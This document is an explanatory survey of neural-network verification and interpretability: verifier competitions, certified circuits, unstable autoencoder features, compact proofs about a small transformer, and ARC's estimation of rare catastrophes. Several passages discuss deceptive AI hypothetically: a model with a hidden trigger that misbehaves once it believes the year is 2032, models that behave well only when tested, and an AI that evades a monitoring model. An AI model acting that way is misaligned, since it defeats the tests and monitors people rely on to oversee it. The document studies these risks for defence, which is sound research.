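The result is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 1 otherwise. A network can have one such unit per clause and add up their results. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. A few more units force each input to be very close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly tell, for any network, whether the output can reach a given value could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem, which no known method can do.

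NP-completeness describes the worst case. Reluplex needed at most a few dozen nested splits on most of the aircraft properties, although each network had 300 units it could have split on. People who understand how a particular network works can sometimes find a much shorter proof than an automatic search would.

### What verifiers can handle now

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

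Thirteen tools took part the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 of the aircraft problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. Some of those problems had originally taken days or never finished. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

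Participants choose problems that are within reach or nearly so, so the 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle most networks. On a set of 60 deliberately difficult problems about image classifiers, the winner solved 38. The number of parameters can also overstate what verifiers can do. The network with 138 million parameters is slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but some of the problems let only one pixel of an image change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than simpler designs. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

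Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The competition winner made one such error, and an unfinished tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. To catch such errors, one set of test problems uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers, an idea taken from the Reluplex proof. The organisers would like every tool to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check.

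### Behaviour without goals

Each of the competition's specifications requires that if the input meets certain conditions, the output meets certain others. A verifier reads every weight to prove this, but the result concerns only the network's behaviour. Two networks that always give the same outputs satisfy the same specifications, even if they work differently inside.

A proof about behaviour can still rule out a specific unwanted behaviour. Suppose someone proved that the maze network moves towards the cheese in every maze of a certain size, wherever the cheese is. We would then know that it doesn't simply head for the top right corner in those mazes, and it would hardly matter there whether it had a goal. But the proof would be possible only because "towards the cheese" can be defined for every maze. A similar proof for a language model would require a definition of which replies are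 acceptable for every prompt.

The competition's safeNLP problems show how hard it is even to describe the inputs a proof should cover. They use tiny networks that classify messages to a chatbot, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Another program first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated variations of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked for a proof that every point in the box gets the same classification. Such a proof doesn't cover every sentence with the same meaning, because a new rephrasing might fall outside the box. It also covers many points that don't correspond to any sentence.

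### Certifying a circuit

A verifier can prove something about a network's internals if the specification compares the network with an explanation of it. The specification does not have to define safe behaviour, because the verifier checks the explanation against the network itself. The proof shows that the explanation is accurate, but not that the network is safe.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. One kind of explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. To test it, researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with fixed values, such as zero or an average, and check whether the output stays about the same. They usually do this on sample inputs, so the circuit may still fail on others.

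For example, when x is larger than y, the distance network's output comes entirely from h₁, so we might propose h₁ alone as the circuit. This circuit sets h₂ to zero, so its error is the value h₂ would have had. Suppose x is between 0.6 and 1 and y is between 0 and 0.4. Then y − x is between −1 and −0.2, so h₂ is always zero and the circuit matches the network exactly in this region. If we widen the region to include x = 0 and y = 1, the error at that point is 1.

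In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automate this check. They combine the original network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. An ordinary verifier can then check whether the two outputs ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance within a region of inputs.

Another weakness of the usual test is that it fixes units at values, such as zero, that they might never take in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also check a circuit against every combination of values that the rest of the network could produce for inputs in the region. To do this, they give the full network a separate input and copy its activations into the parts outside the circuit.

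### When a circuit is small enough

The whole network trivially matches itself, so a useful circuit has to leave something out. Hadad and colleagues define four standards for how small a circuit should be and illustrate them with a toy network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. It combines six parts using XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
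v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Equal parts cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also always gives x₂.

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
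| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally but not globally minimal, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out. Removing just one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works on its own.

The last two examples give different explanations of the same output. The circuit v₁ copies x₂, while the circuit v₂, v₄ computes x₂ by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both match the network on every input. A proof that a circuit is faithful therefore doesn't show that it is the only explanation, and a researcher who finds one circuit may never learn of the other.

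The basic algorithm starts from the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier certifies what is left. Hadad and colleagues prove that the result is subset-minimal if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition because the circuit {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. Under some further assumptions, the condition holds if the verifier checks the inputs and replacement values together.

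Tests on four kinds of image network compared the algorithm with a version that checks only sample inputs. The parts were single units in the digit network and image filters in the others.

| Images | Average parts, from samples | Average parts, certified | Sample-based circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
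| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region because the algorithm rejects any removal it can't certify. The more informative results are how often the ordinary circuits fail and how few extra parts are needed to prevent it. The certified method is slower than the sample-based version, which takes less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet do this for state-of-the-art models.

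### The stand-ins behind features

Some audits of language models look for hidden goals by reading features, which are patterns of activity that researchers interpret as representing concepts. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train another network to stand in for part of the model and read the features from that network.

One common stand-in, the sparse autoencoder, takes the list of activations a at some point in the model, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild the original from them:

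f = φ(W₁a + b₁)
rebuilt a = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂, and pushes most features to zero. The function φ is ReLU or similar. In one layer of GPT-2, an autoencoder converts 768 activations into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical input. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

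Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features persist when the wording changes. In a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online, four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" in Google's Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. They then searched nearby patterns of activations, within the range produced by swapping a single word such as "someone" for a synonym, and found one at which all four features dropped out of the top eight. An auditor relying on the strongest features could have missed what the request was about.

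They repeated the search with Wikipedia sentences and five model families. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, while a major one is a full rewrite of the sentence by a language model. The table gives the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after the attack, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stay, and 0.13 means about 5 do.

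| Model | Stand-in | Minor paraphrase | Major paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
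| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures are probably worse than an auditor would find in practice, because Ladner and Althoff chose words with many meanings and searched the whole box around the activations that the paraphrases produced. If one paraphrase gives the activations (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which neither produces. The worst point in the box may therefore not correspond to any sentence.

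### Certifying a stand-in

A stand-in that always showed the same 20 features would have perfect overlap and reveal nothing, so Ladner and Althoff also measured how closely each stand-in matches the model. They ran the two in parallel, much as Hadad and colleagues did with circuits, and subtracted one output from the other. A verifier then proved an upper limit δ on the difference in any single output value, for every point in the box. An attack that searched for the largest difference gave a lower limit on the worst case.

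For the GPT-2 autoencoder, δ was typically below 1 in layer 1, about as much as the model's own activations can change under such attacks. The match was much worse in later layers. The verifier's loose bounds can't fully explain this, because the attacks also found larger differences there.

When Ladner and Althoff retrained with the size of the certified error added to the loss, δ for the layer 6 autoencoder fell by about 90%. The number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which should make the autoencoder easier to read. But the median δ was still about 50, a large error even allowing for the bigger activations in later layers. Retraining also made the match worse in very small regions. When each activation could vary by only 0.01, the median δ rose from 11 to 30.

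The improvement did little to stabilise the features. After retraining, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box, though more may stay in practice. Some of the instability may also come from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of minor paraphrases, so an accurate stand-in for it should have unstable features too.

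Nobody has yet certified the stand-ins for a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, using a box around activations they had observed. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every output from one box falls inside the next, but for the layer 6 autoencoder the boxes were about five times too small.

Even with a perfect match, a stand-in with too few features might have none for something dangerous, so the auditor would never see it. The features' labels could also be wrong, because the proof covers only the numbers. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding by Thomas Heap and others that automatic scoring rates labels about as highly for an autoencoder from a model with random weights, which has learned no concepts, as for one from a trained model.

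## Short proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues reverse-engineered a very small transformer and used their explanation to prove theorems about how often it gives the right answer. These theorems cover every input the network can receive, while Hadad and colleagues certify a circuit within one region of inputs. Gross and colleagues also proposed using the length of such a proof to measure understanding, because someone who understands a network better should need less calculation to prove what it does.

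### A network that finds the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has about 8,300 weights and a single attention layer, which is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. Unlike most transformers, it has no layers of ReLU-like units. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights. They trained each copy on about 2% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, and the copies gave the correct output for an average of 99.92% of all possible inputs.

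The network gives each input number t a score s and converts the four scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

It then combines the numbers according to these weights:

output = w₁C(t₁) + w₂C(t₂) + w₃C(t₃) + w₄C(t₄) + D(t₄)

C(t) is a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer. D(t₄) is a matching list of much smaller values that depend only on the last number. The network adds the two lists and outputs the answer with the highest total.

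The score s rises by about 1.24 when a number goes up by one, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. C(t) is normally highest at the answer t, so the network copies whichever number has the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input 12, 40, 7, 38, the number 40 gets about 92% of the weight and 38 gets nearly all the rest, so the answer is 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

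### How to measure a proof

Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a number b, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic the program does. They don't count the time people spend working out how the network functions.

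They wrote the argument on paper, without a proof checker, and left the effects of rounded arithmetic for later work.

The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. Gross told Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that it takes about a minute for four numbers. But each extra number makes the set of possible inputs 64 times larger. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3.

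### What each piece of understanding saves

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the output is mostly a weighted average. Mixing two distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worse of them would do alone. To show that the network is right on 12, 40, 7, 38, the program only needs to check inputs that don't mix 12 and 7, such as 12, 40, 12, 38 and 7, 40, 7, 38. It therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the worst possible order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

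To run in less than cubic time, the program can consider only two of these three numbers at a time. If the largest number is 40, for example, it might assume that every other number up to 37 does as much harm as the most harmful of them. It counts the network as wrong on any input where another number is too close to the largest, which ruled out about 7% of inputs for the copy that the researchers studied most closely.

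When the program considers the numbers in pairs, it can also combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part of the calculation contributes 10 when the largest number is 40 and 0 when it is 50, while another part does the reverse. The total is 10 in both cases. If the program finds the minimum of each part separately, it gets 0 + 0 = 0, as if the largest number were 50 and 40 at once. To avoid this, the program can split a part that depends mainly on the largest number into its average for each largest number and a small remainder. It then adds the average to the other part before finding the minimum. This change alone raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

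The structure of the attention scores also allows a proof to use less computation. The scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number being scored. All the rows are nearly the same, and the scores rise steadily with the size of the number being scored. The table is therefore approximately rank one, meaning that multiplying a list of 64 row values by a list of 64 column values nearly reproduces it. A program can use the two lists and put a limit on the error without calculating all 4,096 entries.

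| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The output mostly averages copied numbers, and order hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Numbers well below the largest can share a worst case | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2^22 | 67.5% |
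| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper limit on the leftover error | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The cubic proof greatly reduces the arithmetic and requires little understanding of the network. The last two proofs save no arithmetic on a network this small, although their treatment of attention would require relatively less computation with a larger vocabulary. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the copying step.

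They also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof still worked, giving average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. They measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force leaves 64 output values for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ in total. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

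Shorter proofs thus tend to leave less unexplained. The evidence is modest, because most of the difference is between the brute-force proof and the others. The sub-cubic proof in the table is slightly shorter than the low-rank one but leaves more unexplained. A more informative result is that the researchers got stuck at the copying step, which they also understood least.

Their other main finding is that, among proofs of the same length, the accuracy bound was higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to rank one and therefore matched the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, this difference accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. With more numbers or a larger vocabulary, the figure ranged from 22% to 42%.

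Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds, because people use understanding to shorten a proof, and a shorter proof discards more detail. Bounds are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are of similar length.

*Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for judging interpretability research, recommends this approach for grading explanations from any method and notes that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Other tests can miss one of these. Causal scrubbing, a version of the usual circuit test that randomises the parts left out, would accept the whole network as an explanation of itself. A search for the shortest description of what a perfect network does would produce "it outputs the largest number", which doesn't explain how the network does it. A proof has to connect the description to the weights.

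Gross also suggests using proofs to grade AI-written explanations, such as the labels that language models give to parts of a network. A short proof with a tight bound would be much harder to fake than a plausible label.

### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover values in the weights that no explanation accounts for. Suppose a network adds up 100 values, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total will usually be between −2 and 2, but it could reach 10. A proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for 10. If each of four steps has a worst case ten times its usual size, multiplying the worst cases gives a limit 10,000 times too high.

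The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the leftover parts looked like noise. Multiplied together, these leftovers change the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the error is harmless. But confirming this directly requires multiplying out the matrices, which the short proof was supposed to avoid.

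| How the program limits the error | Largest error it must allow for |
|---|---|
| Multiplies out all four leftover matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiplies out some of them and bounds the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiplies together each matrix's greatest possible stretching of a vector | about 43 |
| Bounds the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiplies together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

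With a limit of 97, the program can't rule out that the network gives more weight to a number that is 13 less than the largest. The quadratic attention proof in the earlier table uses this kind of limit, which helps explain why it proves only 31.6%. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

The noise wasn't entirely random, either. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover weights with random values of similar size, the largest error fell to about 1.3. They suspect training allowed bigger errors for large numbers, where the runner-up tends to be further behind.

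Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would have to describe the growth processes and show that nothing in the body acts as a poison. Interpretability researchers usually study what a network's parts do and spend much less effort showing that the remaining parts do nothing.

Further training might remove some of the noise. Other values are irrelevant to one task but necessary for another, so engineers can't set them to zero. Gross suggests arranging such values systematically. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but confirming this requires comparing every pair. If the directions were chosen by a rule, there could be a short proof that they don't interfere.

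### Proofs for other networks

Later work added the ReLU layers the first network lacked. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip and others, studies networks that add numbers the way a clock does, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had found the algorithm such networks use but had not explained how the ReLU layer carries it out. Yip and his co-authors found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles, one from each unit.

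This explanation makes the proof for that layer much shorter. The proof's length is roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product, as with brute force. For 10,000 weights and a million inputs, that is about a million steps instead of 10 billion. But Gross told Filan that the bounds were poor. The rectangles overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and nobody could explain why these errors cancel so well.

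In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing both. They described an idealised network that uses the symmetry of the group and always gives the right answer. They then calculated how far the real weights could differ from the ideal ones before an answer changed.

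According to Gross, proving things about the ideal network took almost no calculation, and nearly all of each proof dealt with the gap between the ideal and real weights. The methods for handling that gap were those his group had developed for the largest-number task, so they may be reusable for new explanations. The results also support the earlier finding about faithfulness, because a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

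In all these cases, people had to find the explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The proof first calculates how well the model would do if the crosscoder were exact, then limits the error layer by layer:

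error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

K is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference. If each of ten layers could triple a difference, an error of 0.01 at the start could grow to about 590, even if the layers added no new errors.

New errors arise partly because features interact. The proof takes little compute if each unit responds to only one feature at a time, but in ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the input that a unit received from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 60%, and it still rebuilt the activations almost as accurately. The method gives meaningful bounds for single ReLU-type layers, but the errors for the whole model are still too large to prove anything useful.

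### Prospects for larger models

Gross told Filan that he didn't expect compact proofs about deployed language models in their present form. He thought such proofs could be safely shortened only by using very simple facts, such as that a model treats two capitalisations of a word alike, and that more ambitious explanations would probably make the bound meaningless. By this measure alone, he called current interpretability "horrible", though he thought it was doing decently at discovering how networks can perform a task.

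He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to retrain or simplify a model so that things could be proved about it, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are very high. For most purposes, he would rather have an AI write an ordinary program and prove things about that program. Better theorem-proving AI could find explanations people have missed, but it can't find a short proof if none exists.

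The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the original project, is more pessimistic. It considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and is trying to replace proofs with estimates.

### A specification that came free

All the theorems about these small networks concern accuracy on tasks with a known right answer. The specification for the first network is "output the largest of the four numbers", and a one-line program can check whether an output meets it. The method would work with any other exactly defined score, but it doesn't help define one for an AI's goals.

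An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs without a guarantee. The cubic proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is certainly right, so an inspector could give extra weight to dangerous cases, but someone would first have to specify which cases are dangerous.

For a large model, Gross suggested starting with a weak substitute for safety, such as "a second model judges the output safe", and proving that it holds for every input up to some length. Filan objected that an output can look good without being good. Gross replied that a sufficiently short proof would show why the outputs look good, and people could then judge whether the reason was reassuring.

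He also argued that a narrow theorem can rule out a lot. If a web browser provably never prints unless the user clicks "print", then no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print. But an AI with a bad goal could avoid every output that the second model would flag, so the theorem about its outputs would not rule out a bad goal.

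## ARC's attempt to predict a network from its structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace proofs about networks with mechanistic estimates, predictions of a network's average output deduced from its structure rather than from sampled runs. An estimate guarantees nothing, but it doesn't have to allow for the worst case as a proof does. ARC hopes to use them to learn how likely an AI is to do something catastrophic, even when the chance is too small to detect with any practical number of tests.

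### A best guess in place of a proof

Proving that something has no pattern can be very hard. Mathematicians expect one tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to reason about networks in the same informal way. An estimator computes its estimate as if there were no pattern, and revises it when somebody points one out.

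When a network adds up 100 values, each either 0.1 or −0.1, a proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for a total as high as 10. An estimator that treats the signs as unrelated predicts a total of 0, with a typical error of about 1. If the first 50 values are then shown to be positive, the estimate becomes 5.

ARC tried estimating the accuracy of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It used roughly the same explanation as the cubic proof, but its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's lower bound. However, an estimate can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important pattern. ARC hopes to make this unlikely by searching thoroughly for structure.

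### Catastrophes too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how an estimate could make an AI safer. The scheme needs a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads an output of the model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Engineers search for a distribution of inputs, D, that makes catastrophes as likely as possible. At the same time, they train M to make them as unlikely as possible. Both steps use the probability of a catastrophe:

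P = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

The simplest way to measure P is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes. But if P is one in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly produce none, so the training will have nothing to correct.

Suppose the detector's internals show that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also the model's internals show that the conditions are independent and that each holds for one input in a million. Then P is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring P by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring each condition separately would take about a million runs, or 3 million in total.

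The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger made all three hold at once, P would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. The explanation therefore has to include any common cause.

A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ applies only to inputs from D, and the same event could be common in real use. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice a wrong detail, such as the name of the president. Testers with a good estimator could instead fill in the details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the newspapers would be convincing by luck. Perhaps one unit in the model checks the president's name and two others check other details. The estimator could detect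 from the weights that the bad behaviour follows when all three units are active, even if nobody had found a newspaper that activates them all.

So far, a black-box method has estimated such probabilities in language models better than methods that look inside the model. Hilton describes tests on models with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model's top choice for the next word being some unlikely word such as "tree". The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs. One white-box method split the final activations from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turns 1,000 runs into a million artificial ones. It beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, the black-box method, did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare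 event more common, then corrects for the change. ARC went back to simpler networks to find out why its own approach fell short.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for those results would adjust its estimate only for the 100 tested inputs, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001.

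This guards against models that behave well only when they recognise a test. To justify an estimate of 1, somebody has to find out why the network outputs 1.

The reason may be simple structure, such as an input shared by two parts of a circuit. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each of these two conditions holds for a quarter of random inputs, so treating them as independent gives an estimated average output of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the true average is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both conditions. With an explanation that includes the shared input, we can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

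The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, with the right explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Let θ be the network's weights and π the explanation, which may be about as long as θ. The estimator G may use as much computation as N runs of the network. A first version of the principle requires that

(G(θ, π, N) − E[M(x)])² ≤ Var[M(x)] / N

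The right-hand side is the squared error we expect from averaging N random runs. For a network that outputs 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005.

This version fails because π could simply contain the value of E[M(x)], which G could then copy. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, c, called the context. G has to estimate the average output for a context chosen at random after π is fixed:

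E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]] / N

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions. π can't list that many answers, so it has to describe something about the network that helps answer most of the questions.

Even this version would not be enough for safety. If P is 10⁻¹⁸ and N is 3 million, an estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, far below the limit of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. It matches sampling, which would almost certainly find no catastrophes either. ARC therefore needs an estimator that does much better than the principle requires. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, because they contain so much structure to exploit, which is a reasonable hope but doesn't follow from the principle.

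### Finding the explanation during training

The principle is only that a good explanation exists. ARC has a stronger version in which a second program tracks the training and builds the explanation as the network learns. This program may take about as long as the training, which would roughly double the total computation. The explanation could be as large and obscure as the network, so people would probably not be able to read it, and an algorithm would read it instead.

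Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from the code except how the program behaves. Michael Winer of ARC points out that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. But a program that monitored the training could record each piece of structure before it was hidden. If Winer is right, an inspector who receives only the finished weights can't always determine an AI's goals, however good the tools are.

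### Surprise accounting

To judge whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up how much coincidence it leaves. One bit of surprise is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side. The rule is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR of random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output then carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. The best explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so one half is always TRUE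 and the OR of the two must be TRUE.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23 bits are 1 for the OR gate, 15 for the matching pattern of NOT gates, and 7 for the matching pairs of AND and OR gates.

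For a trained network, ARC compares an explanation's total, in bits, with the amount of selection that training applied. If training in effect picked one set of weights out of 2⁴⁰, it applied 40 bits of selection. ARC would then say that an explanation with a total of 40 bits gives full understanding, because it leaves nothing unaccounted for. An explanation with a total of 400 bits would still rely on coincidences that training can't account for.

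### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing claims to understand a network completely. The networks ARC has studied most are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They process the numbers one at a time, updating a set of ReLU units after each.

The smallest of the three that ARC describes has 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right. After reading x, its two units are

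u = ReLU(x)
v = ReLU(−x)

After reading y, they become

u = ReLU(y − x)
v = ReLU(x − y)

The first position's score is u − v, which equals y − x, and the second's is v − u, which equals x − y. If y is larger, the first position correctly gets the higher score, since it holds the smaller number.

The trained network's weights have the same signs as these but different sizes. ARC showed that the inputs fall into six regions, and that in each region the difference between the two scores has the form ax − by, with a and b positive. In four regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, a and b have to be almost equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. If a is 1 and b is 1.0005, for example, the network puts x = 1.0003 and y = 1 in the wrong order. ARC used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000,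 very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in four regions
- 22 bits for the close match between a and b in the other two

Getting the weights to match this closely probably took about that much selection during training, so ARC is fairly confident that it fully understands this network.

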